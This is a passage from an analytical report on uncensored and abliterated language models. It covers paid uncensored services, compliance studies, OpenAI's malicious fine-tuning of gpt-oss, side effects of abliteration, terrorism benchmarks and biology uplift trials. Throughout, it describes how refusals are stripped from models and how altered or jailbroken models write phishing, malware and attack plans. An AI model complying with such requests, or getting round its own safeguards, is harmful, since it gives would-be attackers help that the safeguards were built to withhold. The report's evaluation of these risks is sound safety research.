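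Andy Arditi, whose research on refusal led to abliteration, is less certain. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker.

### Paid services

Running a large model at home requires expensive hardware, and some companies now sell access to uncensored models that they host. One is Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the technique. At the end of August 2026 it launched a model based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and in October it added a cheaper one based on a DeepSeek model. Wright (2026) points out in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that the timing was poor, because website owners were rushing to fix newly disclosed flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites.

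The company's website, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, is aimed at security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors. Moderators, for instance, may need thousands of realistic examples of abuse to train a filter, and an ordinary model may refuse to write them. The company promises that by default it keeps no record of what customers type, and it lets them set rules for refusing or rewriting certain requests. A spokesperson told Wright that the models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

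Critics doubt that this is enough. According to Wright, TechCrunch found that the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing passwords from a web browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The test shows that the model was willing to answer, but not whether its answers were any good. It does expose a weakness in the company's case, because rules that a customer writes can restrain the customer's employees but not a customer who means harm. If the company keeps no records, it also can't look for past misuse.

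Venice.ai sells uncensored models alongside mainstream ones such as GPT and Claude. It commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and reported that this version refused 2.2% of requests in its tests. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of the model on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub projects that used either the model or Venice's service. Most of the kinds of project it found on GitHub, including chatbots, coding assistants and security tools, also appear among the hobbyists' work, but at least one project was a copy of a chatbot that criminals had used.

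In *Unleashed AI*, an article for the security company Certo, Taylor reports that Venice was attracting interest on hacking forums and that Certo's testers got it to write phishing emails and malicious code. A subscription cost $18 a month. Interest on a forum is weak evidence of use, and Taylor doesn't compare Venice's output with what the testers could have got elsewhere.

Such services were hard to find a year earlier. In October 2025 Sokhansanj looked through the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large reseller of access to AI models, and found only one that was uncensored. By late 2026 another reseller, AllModels, was offering abliterated versions of DeepSeek and Z.ai models from several competing suppliers on its *Abliterated Model Router* page. We can't measure growth by comparing two different resellers, but the competing suppliers do show that a market has formed. These models are also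 much bigger than those people usually run at home. Hugging Face lists the DeepSeek model at 763 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as a typical uncensored model on a laptop.

Customers of these services give up the privacy of a local model and rely on the company's promises instead. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how a service can back up such a promise. The model runs on protected hardware, which signs a certificate identifying the exact code that is running, and customers can check the certificate before they send anything. Customers have reason to check. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. After his findings, OpenRouter disconnected three providers.

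### What nobody can observe

A company that runs a chatbot can study what people ask it, but nobody can do the same for models that run on people's own computers. All the evidence on local use therefore comes from people who published code, posted about what they did or got caught. It misses novelists who use a model quietly and criminals who are careful.

A representative survey of the general population would fill part of the gap. A poll on a forum for AI hobbyists would reach only hobbyists. The survey would have to be large, because if one adult in a hundred had used an uncensored model in the past year, a sample of 2,000 people would include only about 20 of them, too few to compare their reasons. It would need to describe the models in plain words, since many users of a role-play website won't know what kind of model it runs on. It should ask how often people used one and for what.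 Asking the same questions about ordinary chatbots would show which uses are specific to uncensored models.

People won't readily admit to sexual or criminal uses, but survey researchers can estimate how common some of them are with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four innocuous activities and report only how many they have done. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive activity. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who have done the sensitive activity, without anyone having to confess to it. The method needs even larger samples than ordinary questions do, so it might reveal how common erotic use is, or perhaps petty fraud, but it couldn't detect the handful of people who might want help with a bomb.

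## Does removing refusals add to what a model can do?

An uncensored model answers more requests than the original, but that doesn't mean its answers are any better. Some well-known studies both removed a model's refusals and trained it further on a dangerous subject, which makes it easy to mistake greater willingness to answer for greater ability.

### How often altered models comply

Besides counting uncensored models, Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The altered models complied with an average of 80.0% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. (A preprint of the paper gave 74.1% and 18.8%.) The gap was especially large for harmful instructions, a category that includes fraud. Ordinary models almost never gave them, while altered models did so more than three-quarters of the time.

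GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgment on 99.7% of a sample of 300. Only some of the altered models had their originals among the five ordinary ones, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, the altered models are much more willing to answer, and the gap is so wide that better matching would hardly close it.

The test provides very little evidence about whether the answers were useful. Sokhansanj counted any full or partial answer as compliance, and nobody graded the answers for accuracy, so a fluent but entirely wrong answer would have counted the same as a correct one. For example, the recipe in *The Anarchist Cookbook* for a drug that doesn't exist would have counted as compliance.

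Many of the requests also needed no special knowledge. Some asked for prejudiced or misleading writing, and others would break only Chinese rules on political speech. Almost any model can write a false rumour if it doesn't refuse, so whether it refuses is most of what matters for requests like these. Answering a request that depends on difficult technical facts also requires getting those facts right.

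The results for models of different sizes also suggest that compliance is a poor guide to usefulness. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as one with 70 billion, even though larger models generally know more.

Sokhansanj concludes that people who want to misuse a model can remove its safeguards without giving up capability. That may be true, but his evidence is thin. He found that 2.6% of the altered models' answers were nonsensical and another 0.6% were errors. So the altered models still worked, but they could have lost knowledge.

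### The "Spicy" model

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test of what an uncensored model could contribute to a catastrophe, a hackathon at MIT described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They asked 17 people, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to play bioterrorists trying to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The researchers chose a virus that would probably fail to spread today, because most people have some immunity to its descendants.

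Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights. The "Base" version was Meta's ordinary chat model. For the "Spicy" version, the team took a model that other developers had already uncensored and trained it further on published virology papers. Participants had to be open about their pretended intentions and could search the web for papers the models suggested.

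Base almost always refused. Spicy nearly always tried to help, though it often raised ethical objections first. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to obtain the virus, but one came very close. All but one participant said that Spicy was much more helpful than Base. The team concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, no matter how good their safeguards were.

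The anonymous blogger 1a3orn was unconvinced by this kind of evidence. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper about restricting powerful open models. Apart from statements by Anthropic, which rested on data that outsiders couldn't see, the only evidence 1a3orn found was one "extremely questionable" experiment without a control group. The hackathon had no control group either. Every participant had both models and the web, so nobody can tell how far they would have got with the web alone. A finding that Spicy was more helpful than Base is also less impressive because Base was refusing to help.

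One of the paper's co-authors, who posts on the discussion forum LessWrong as a_g, accepted much of the criticism and agreed that the paper doesn't really answer whether the open models of the time were worse than internet search. The co-author also agreed that the paper hadn't been clear enough about Spicy's extra virology training, which made it look as though the team had taught the model something dangerous and then reported that the model was dangerous. The team revised the paper to say that this training "didn't appreciably help" with the information the model produced.

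The extra virology training cost about $20, so its failure doesn't show that a serious attempt to teach a model virology would fail too. But if it added almost nothing, then the difference the participants noticed was in how readily the models answered. In their own tests, Gopal and colleagues also found that Base had the same capabilities as Spicy, but that it took laborious jailbreaking to get at them.

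They also found that Spicy could supply all the key information in under an hour to someone who could recognise and ignore its mistakes. The participants mostly couldn't, and lost a lot of time looking for papers the model had invented.

On the missing comparison, a_g replied that the team was mainly concerned about future models, which would know more and invent less. The paper says this too, starting with its title. It uses Base as a stand-in for a future model with good safeguards, and Spicy for the same model with them removed. This is a reasonable way to show that safeguards in the weights won't last, but it can't show how much a future model would know, or how much that would add to what a search engine could find. The paper relies on the expectation that models would keep improving to answer those questions. Models have improved, but the hackathon was never much evidence that they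 would.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

Training Llama 2 on a small set of virology papers added little to what it could do. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that a determined group could do far more. He said a tool tuned for biology could be riskier than a general chatbot, though the physical work would remain very difficult.

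OpenAI tested this in 2025 on gpt-oss-120b, before releasing the model's weights to the public. It trained the model to be as useful as possible for harm and measured the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the ability to build a model of this quality from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the hobbyists who make most uncensored models. OpenAI also used its own best training methods, which few outsiders could match.

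The team first removed only the model's refusals. The model then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and did as well as before on a test of difficult science questions. Next, the team trained separate versions to improve at biology and at cybersecurity.

#### Biology

The biology version was fine-tuned on specialist questions and trained to use a web browser more effectively. Its scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts, who scored about 20%.

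The initial score of zero measured the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge, so the jump from zero to better than the experts overstates the gain in capability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser, neither of which puts new biological knowledge into the weights. The browser does make the model more useful by letting it look things up, but gpt-oss could already use one before the attack.

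Even after all this, the model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Some of the test questions came from scientists' unpublished procedures and were designed to test tacit knowledge. A written test can only approximate a test of tacit knowledge, so the result doesn't show how well the model would guide someone doing laboratory work.

The team also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit where several of the hackathon's organisers worked, it did about as well as o3 on average.

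The maliciously trained gpt-oss had a small lead over other open models. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on one test and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on another. It was statistically tied with three rivals on the threat questions, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser on the SecureBio tests. It was clearly ahead on the unpublished laboratory procedures, but gpt-oss was already clearly ahead on those before any malicious training.

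#### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, the special training achieved very little. After training on 264 puzzles of the kind that security students solve in competitions, the model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain could be due to chance. When tested on breaking into five simulated computer networks, both the model and o3 scored zero without hints.

Because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, removing refusals could not help it do them. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up too soon on approaches that were working. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on these general skills, so a little more practice on hacking puzzles didn't help much. A better general model would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, even if nobody trained it to hack.

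#### Leaving biology out of the training text

OpenAI had also tried to limit gpt-oss's biological knowledge by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. This doesn't seem to have made the model much weaker at biology. In OpenAI's tests, with refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text hadn't been cut in the same way.

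The result shows that a company can't assume a model lacks knowledge of a subject just because it was trained on less material about it. It doesn't show that filtering is useless, because the two models differ in other ways, and a model trained on half as much material about a subject may still learn most of it. The comparison also doesn't test removing a subject entirely.

#### How far to trust the results

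The main gap in the comparison is that OpenAI didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 the way it did its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do at worst. Fine-tuning them too would probably shrink the lead of gpt-oss, and with it the marginal risk of releasing the model. A smaller lead would also mean that the open models already available were more capable of harm than their scores suggest.

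OpenAI may have underestimated its own model as well. It had limited specialised data and gave the model only basic tools. The company also had a stake in the result because it wanted to release the model. It did ask for outside criticism, and METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. But the review was deliberately narrow, and OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

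The study shows fairly well that, for one strong model in 2025, an expensive attack gained less from new training than from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a browser. This suggests that less sophisticated attackers could also get at a model's abilities, but that even sophisticated ones may not be able to push it far beyond what it already knew. The findings may not apply to later models or to attackers with better data.

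### What abliteration costs

OpenAI removed refusals carefully, with a large team and plenty of computing power. Most people who use uncensored models use ones that a hobbyist has altered, often by abliteration. Such a crude edit might damage other things the model has learned.

Removing refusals usually does little damage to a model's general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, before and after removing the refusal direction. Four scored slightly higher afterwards and two scored lower. The biggest change was a drop from 74.7% to 72.6%. Removing a random direction instead changed scores by no more than 0.6 points, so the 2.1-point drop may be real damage, though with 1,000 questions some of it could be chance. None of the six models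 became noticeably more knowledgeable, and nothing about the edit suggests that they would.

A test like this could still miss damage elsewhere. Arditi and colleagues, who discovered the refusal direction, found that their edited models did about as well as before on most general tests but worse on one about common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models are trained to avoid. The edit may have removed the models' tendency to reject popular falsehoods along with their tendency to refuse requests.

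Abliteration may harm the performance of larger models more. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at West Point, the US military academy, warns that abliterating the most advanced models is uncertain and can often make them perform worse. So results from models that fit on a home computer may not apply to the much larger ones that companies sell access to.

#### Changes in behaviour

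A model can keep its test scores and still behave differently. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes in a task unrelated to harm. He had models predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the following week, using the same news and analysis each time. He compared an ordinary Gemma model from Google with an abliterated copy, did the same with a Qwen model, and collected 21,600 predictions. The ordinary models never refused the task, so any difference had to be a side effect of abliteration.

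Both abliterated models predicted a rise more often than their originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. A rising market can't explain this, because both models in each pair were given the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The altered models weren't any better at picking shares. They made money when the market went up and lost it when the market went down, as you'd expect from a bias towards predicting rises.

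When he prompted both altered models to criticise their own decisions, they wrote more but used fewer words of doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109, while Gemma's fell by only 0.008. This doesn't fit well with the idea that abliteration just makes a model less inhibited, which should have raised confidence in both.

Fafuła registered his prediction about optimism before collecting the data, so that finding is the most reliable of these. The result on doubt words is more tentative because he chose the list of words afterwards. He also tested only one kind of decision, in Polish, and the abliterated models all came from one maker. He can't tell whether the models became more optimistic about shares or more positive about everything.

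The second possibility would matter more for misuse. A model that expresses less doubt without being better informed is worse for a beginner, who relies on the warnings to know when to stop. It might also encourage a bad plan more readily, which was Hunter's worry about the bubbly tone of some abliterated models. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over from shares to weapons, but an experiment on a harmless practical task, such as repairing an appliance, could test it.

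Fafuła also ran into technical problems with models that hobbyists alter. A pilot study had suggested that abliteration removed a model's doubt, but the two models in it had been compressed with different software, and a cleaner comparison overturned the result. Later he found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled his instructions, so he fixed the file and reran the whole test. An ordinary user who downloads such a model may never notice the fault, and will get worse answers than the model could otherwise give.

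### What the base model contributes

None of these studies found that removing refusals gives a model new knowledge. An uncensored model is roughly as capable as the original, perhaps slightly less so, and its general behavior sometimes changes. The original model's capability is a better guide to what an uncensored version could do for a malicious user than how thoroughly someone removed its refusals. For example, a 2023 model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a 2026 model that still refuses one request in five.

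Gopal and colleagues put the cost of training Llama-2-70B at around $5 million and the cost of uncensoring it at $200. Most of the money goes into building the model's capabilities, which the company that releases it has already paid for. Companies also haven't found a way to stop others from removing the safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team tested 21 leading open-weight models and could get past the protections of every one.

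Uncensored models also become more capable over time, whereas the Cookbook contained the same information in 1991 as in 1971. Anyone who wanted a better manual than Powell's had to write one, but people who uncensor models don't need to know anything about weapons. When a company releases a stronger open model, they can apply the same techniques to it, and the result will be more capable than the last uncensored model because it started from a stronger one.

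A stronger model isn't necessarily more dangerous in every field. It may be much better at mathematics but no better at chemistry, and its developer may have kept some hazardous material out of its training text. Closed models and search engines also improve, so an uncensored model can become more capable without providing more uplift.

Wallace and colleagues judged that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open models, but they shared Tse and colleagues' concern about small increases over successive releases. They thought even small open models might eventually cross OpenAI's "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

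## Do the answers go beyond what a web search finds?

An uncensored model can pass on only what its base model learned and what a user or a search tool gives it. Some tests don't compare that with what a person could have found anyway. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks and questioned ten popular chatbots. According to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, for instance by suggesting places to attack. The test exposed poor safeguards, but a boy could also pick a target with a map and a search engine, and the count doesn't show whether the chatbots gave him better help.

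### Marking an answer against a search

Suppose a tester asks a model how to fix the stuck shutter of a 1960s camera, and asks a competent person to find the answer online. A camera repairer then marks both answers out of ten without knowing which is which. If the model's answer gets 6 and the person's gets 4, the model's uplift on this question is two points.

The result depends on the search as much as on the model. In ten minutes, the searcher might find a general article that scores 4. In two hours, they might find a scan of the manufacturer's service manual that scores 8, and the same model answer would now score lower than the search. A tester can therefore make the result more alarming by using a hasty search, or more reassuring by using a skilled searcher such as a librarian. The search can also be weak by accident if the searcher doesn't know what the part is called.

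It isn't obvious how long the searcher should get. A model answers in seconds, and nobody finds much by searching for that long, so giving both the same time would make almost any model look useful. Giving the searcher a month would hide a real advantage, because most people would give up long before then. The sensible limit is the time the person in question would actually spend searching. That varies widely, so an answer that keeps a bored teenager from giving up might have been no use to someone as patient as Breivik.

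The repairer also has to mark the answers for accuracy, because comparing only the amount of detail would give higher marks to answers with made-up details. A detailed answer that confidently recommends a step that breaks the shutter is worse than no answer.

### A benchmark for terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, applied this kind of comparison to its own field. It published the results of a self-funded pilot in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026).

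The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed). The models ranged in size from seven billion parameters to the largest commercial ones. Two were uncensored versions that outsiders had made and posted on ordinary hosting sites. The requests, all in English, covered 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse on the team's list (151 in the press release). The user in each request admitted wanting to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Each prompt got one answer, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

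The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they objected to the request but answered it anyway. The team judged that about a third of all responses gave help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. Since a full refusal can't give such help, about three-quarters of the 43% of responses that weren't full refusals must have done so. That is a surprisingly high rate if the person doing the web search was competent.

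On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine of them gave at least one that the team considered accurate and specific enough to act on. At least seven of those nine were ordinary models with their refusals intact. An uncensored model therefore adds less, because some ordinary models already gave dangerous answers to people who simply asked.

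The two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, but the press release gives no separate figure for how many of their answers were better than the search results. Given the evidence that removing refusals doesn't add knowledge, these models probably answered more often than their originals would have, with answers of about the same quality.

Across all the models, compliance was 17% when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, with the same technical content. An attacker can lie, so 42% is the fairer figure to compare with the uncensored models' rate, which was still more than twice as high.

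The difference also varies by subject. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of questions about several other kinds of weapon. Removing refusals changes the answers much more on the subjects developers guarded most closely than on those where the original model would usually have answered anyway.

Claude, a closed model from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open one from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two uncensored models and two from Mistral ranked lowest. An open model can evidently refuse as reliably as a closed one, but Falcon3's result applies only to unaltered copies.

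### How good was the search?

The team built the baseline with software that ran web searches equivalent to each prompt and compiled what a competent person could find in a comparable time. The team then graded the difference between this baseline and the model's answer. This design is much better than counting refusals, but its value depends on details that outsiders can't check from the press release.

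The press release describes uplift as help beyond what is "easily found by web search", which is a lower standard than a competent person's best effort. For example, the model's camera answer, which scored 6, is better than what is easily found but worse than the service manual.

The search software could also have found less than a person would. If it ran on a model with ordinary safeguards, it may have declined to look for dangerous material or left it out of the summary. If it returned nothing, nearly any answer would go beyond it. A web search would also miss anything that exists only in print, which may include some of the old underground manuals.

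But the software may have been better than a person in another way, because it also assembled the results it found. Someone using a search engine has to do the assembly alone, which may be the hardest part for a beginner. If the software did it well, the baseline already included some of the help people want from a language model, so the benchmark understates uplift.

Seeing the searches would settle much of this. The press release doesn't include them, and there is a good reason not to publish them in full, because they would give readers a collection of the most useful attack material on the web. The team could still publish how many searches the software ran, how long it took, and what marks the search results got. It could also show its complete working for a few harmless questions, or let vetted specialists inspect the rest.

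#### Who did the marking

Tech Against Terrorism didn't say in the press release who graded the responses, whether specialists checked the technical ones, or how often two graders agreed. By contrast, Inspect Evals' *CTI-REALM*, a test of cyberdefence skills, names the AI model that grades part of the work and reports that it was calibrated against human judgments on 20 samples.

A grader that agrees with people on all 20 samples could still plausibly be wrong as often as 14% of the time. It takes about 100 samples without a disagreement to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 3%.

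An error rate of 3% would move the finding that a third of responses beat the search by only a few percentage points, but it could have a much larger effect on the finding that 15 models gave "at least one" such answer about the most dangerous weapons. If each model gave 20 answers on these subjects and none of them beat the search, a grader that wrongly passed 3% of answers would have a 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, chance of passing at least one from a given model. About 12 of the 27 models would then be wrongly counted as giving uplift.

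Those numbers are invented, and the real error rate may be much lower. Error is also a less likely explanation for the nine models whose answers met the stricter standard. But the count of 15 is weaker evidence than it looks, and the team could strengthen it by publishing how many such answers each model gave.

The results for individual subjects also rest on little data. The nearly 2,500 responses cover 27 models, 26 types of misuse and three wordings, or slightly more than one response per combination. One model's result on one type of misuse therefore depends on three or four answers.

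Tech Against Terrorism calls the pilot a "deliberately conservative floor" because a real user could persist after a refusal. That is a fair description of the results for how often models answer, but the true figure for uplift could be below a third, because a weak baseline would have made that estimate too high. Results for the 126 types of misuse that the team hasn't tested could also be better or worse than those for the 26 it has.

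### The October results

In October 2026 the organisation shared the results of a larger round of tests with CBS News, which reported them in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. It tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, some of which began with the user saying they were a terrorist, and three in five models failed.

A model failed if it gave a single complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 overall. This strict standard makes sense because an attacker may need only one good answer, but more models will fail it as testers ask more questions. A model that gives such an answer to one in 200 requests has a 39% chance of failing after 100 requests and a 78% chance after 300. The three-in-five figure is a share of models, while the pilot's one-third is a share of responses, so comparing them can't show whether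 things got worse.

According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), every abliterated model failed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after. The altered version gave detailed responses about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, which the original had refused to discuss. This clean before-and-after comparison, which Sokhansanj's test of compliance mostly lacked, leaves little doubt that abliteration can remove a model's safeguards almost completely.

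The altered Llama has only eight billion parameters and contains far less information than the leading models, so its score of 3 doesn't make it about 30 times as dangerous. The same score would be much more worrying for a large model released in late 2026.

### When the answer is wrong

Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation behind the benchmark, accepts that confident nonsense gives no uplift. On weapons, fifteen models in the pilot went beyond public information, but only nine gave answers that the team called accurate and actionable. The other six may have given accurate answers that were too incomplete to act on, or answers that contained more than the search results but were wrong. By Hadley's definition, wrong answers would give no uplift.

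Small error rates compound in instructions with many steps. If repairing the camera takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole set is right only about 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 99% per step, it is right about 90% of the time. One model can therefore sound almost as good as another and be far less useful. A modest improvement in a base model's accuracy could also make its uncensored versions much more helpful, so a reassuring result from an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

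Beginners are the least able to spot a wrong step, and they were also the most at risk from the underground manuals. Search results give them some protection because they come from several writers, who may contradict one another and so alert a careful reader to a possible error. A model usually blends its sources into one fluent answer. Asking it the same question several times can expose made-up details if the answers differ, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

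Few published evaluations compare a model's answers on these subjects with those of specialists. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did, and the maliciously trained version outscored the specialists on one set of questions. But most would-be attackers aren't specialists, so it would be more useful to compare the model's answers with what they could find by searching.

### Old information, put together

Comparing facts one at a time can also miss what a model contributes. The service manual, an old forum post and a supplier's catalogue might each contain part of what the camera's owner needs. A model that combined them correctly would save the owner a day's work without adding any new facts.

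According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report released on 18 November 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, four of the most used chatbots turned existing information into feasible attack plans within hours. A benchmark that only tested whether each fact was already online would have shown no uplift.

GAO checked the plans through its own research and surveillance and by interviewing experts, which is more convincing than a grade from an AI model. It estimated that the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months, but its summary doesn't describe a second team that did the same job without AI, so the time saved is less certain than the quality of the plans.

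The chatbots were also ordinary commercial ones, so the testers had to get around safeguards, a step they could have skipped with an uncensored model. The companies could also have noticed the testers and cut them off, which can't happen on a private computer. Whether an uncensored model would have produced equally good plans depends on how well it combines information, and most of those people run at home are much smaller than the four GAO tested.

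### After the first answer

A tester who asks one question and grades one answer also misses any help that comes from follow-up questions. The camera's owner can report that the shutter still sticks and ask what to try next. Hadley argues that even small pieces of help, such as a corrected misunderstanding or some encouragement at a moment of doubt, add up over a long exchange. That is plausible, but mistakes add up too. Such exchanges help most when a failed attempt does little harm and the user can describe what went wrong. A failed explosive, unlike a failed camera repair, may injure the user and end the exchange.

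A fair test of conversations would also let the searcher run new searches or ask on a forum. Some researchers are starting to test longer exchanges. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that Digital Public Square is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. The benchmark uses AI to simulate conversations with people who may be moving towards violence, and should help to show whether chatbots encourage them or calm them down. It won't show whether technical advice gets better over a conversation, because a simulated user can't try the advice out. To test that, a tester would have to give real people a broken camera and count how many of them fixed it.

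## Do people achieve more with a model than with the internet alone?

Researchers have run tests like this on people, using biology questions and laboratory work instead of broken cameras. In these controlled trials, they randomly choose which participants get a model as well as the internet. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar in talent and determination, so a clear difference in success is probably due to the model.

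A trial tests the user's part of the task, which grading a model's text leaves out. A model may be able to give the right answer, but the user still has to ask for it, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the instructions. Researchers running a trial also don't have to decide how good the comparison search should be, because the people in the internet group do their own searching and give up when they naturally would.

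### Written plans and test questions

The first trials of this kind, in 2024, tested planning. RAND, an American policy research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, and expert judges found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a model and those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating a biological threat. Those who had GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence from early controlled studies as limited. The models in the 2024 trials were also much weaker than today's.

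In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices got about 5% right using the internet alone and over 17% with leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rise from 5% to 17% is a big improvement, and "more than three times as accurate" is probably the safest way to describe it, since 17% is about three and a half times 5%. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, which is roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data. The paper labels the interval as an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. At 5% there is one success for every 19 failures, and at 17% there is one for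 about every five, so the odds rise almost fourfold.

On a test of practical virology problems, the novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts without models, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, scored 22.2%. The novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took.

The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task in which every participant received the scientific paper that described the method. The internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper turned the task from finding the right source into understanding it. If they are right, much of a model's value on the other tasks may have come from locating public information, and a model would be much less useful to someone who already has the right document than to someone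 who doesn't know where to look. This explanation is tentative because it rests on one task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The models often did better alone than the people using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, so the novices must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Novices with models did score higher than the best model on one general exam, but a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online.

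People with models were still overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. Such overconfidence matters little in a quiz but could be dangerous in practical work.

The study's main weakness is that only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models, so the results depend heavily on how well those ten used a model. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure from separate research. Non-experts who used models to write a procedure for a virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

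### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A person with a feasible written procedure still has much to do to complete an experiment. Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of what people can do in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

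The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Both groups received only safety training and four hours of instruction on how to use models. They were given goals but no procedures, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

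The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. The internet group could watch videos and read forums but couldn't post questions. The researchers also blocked its access to AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports results for the separate tasks, which mostly favoured the group with models.

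| Task | With models | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

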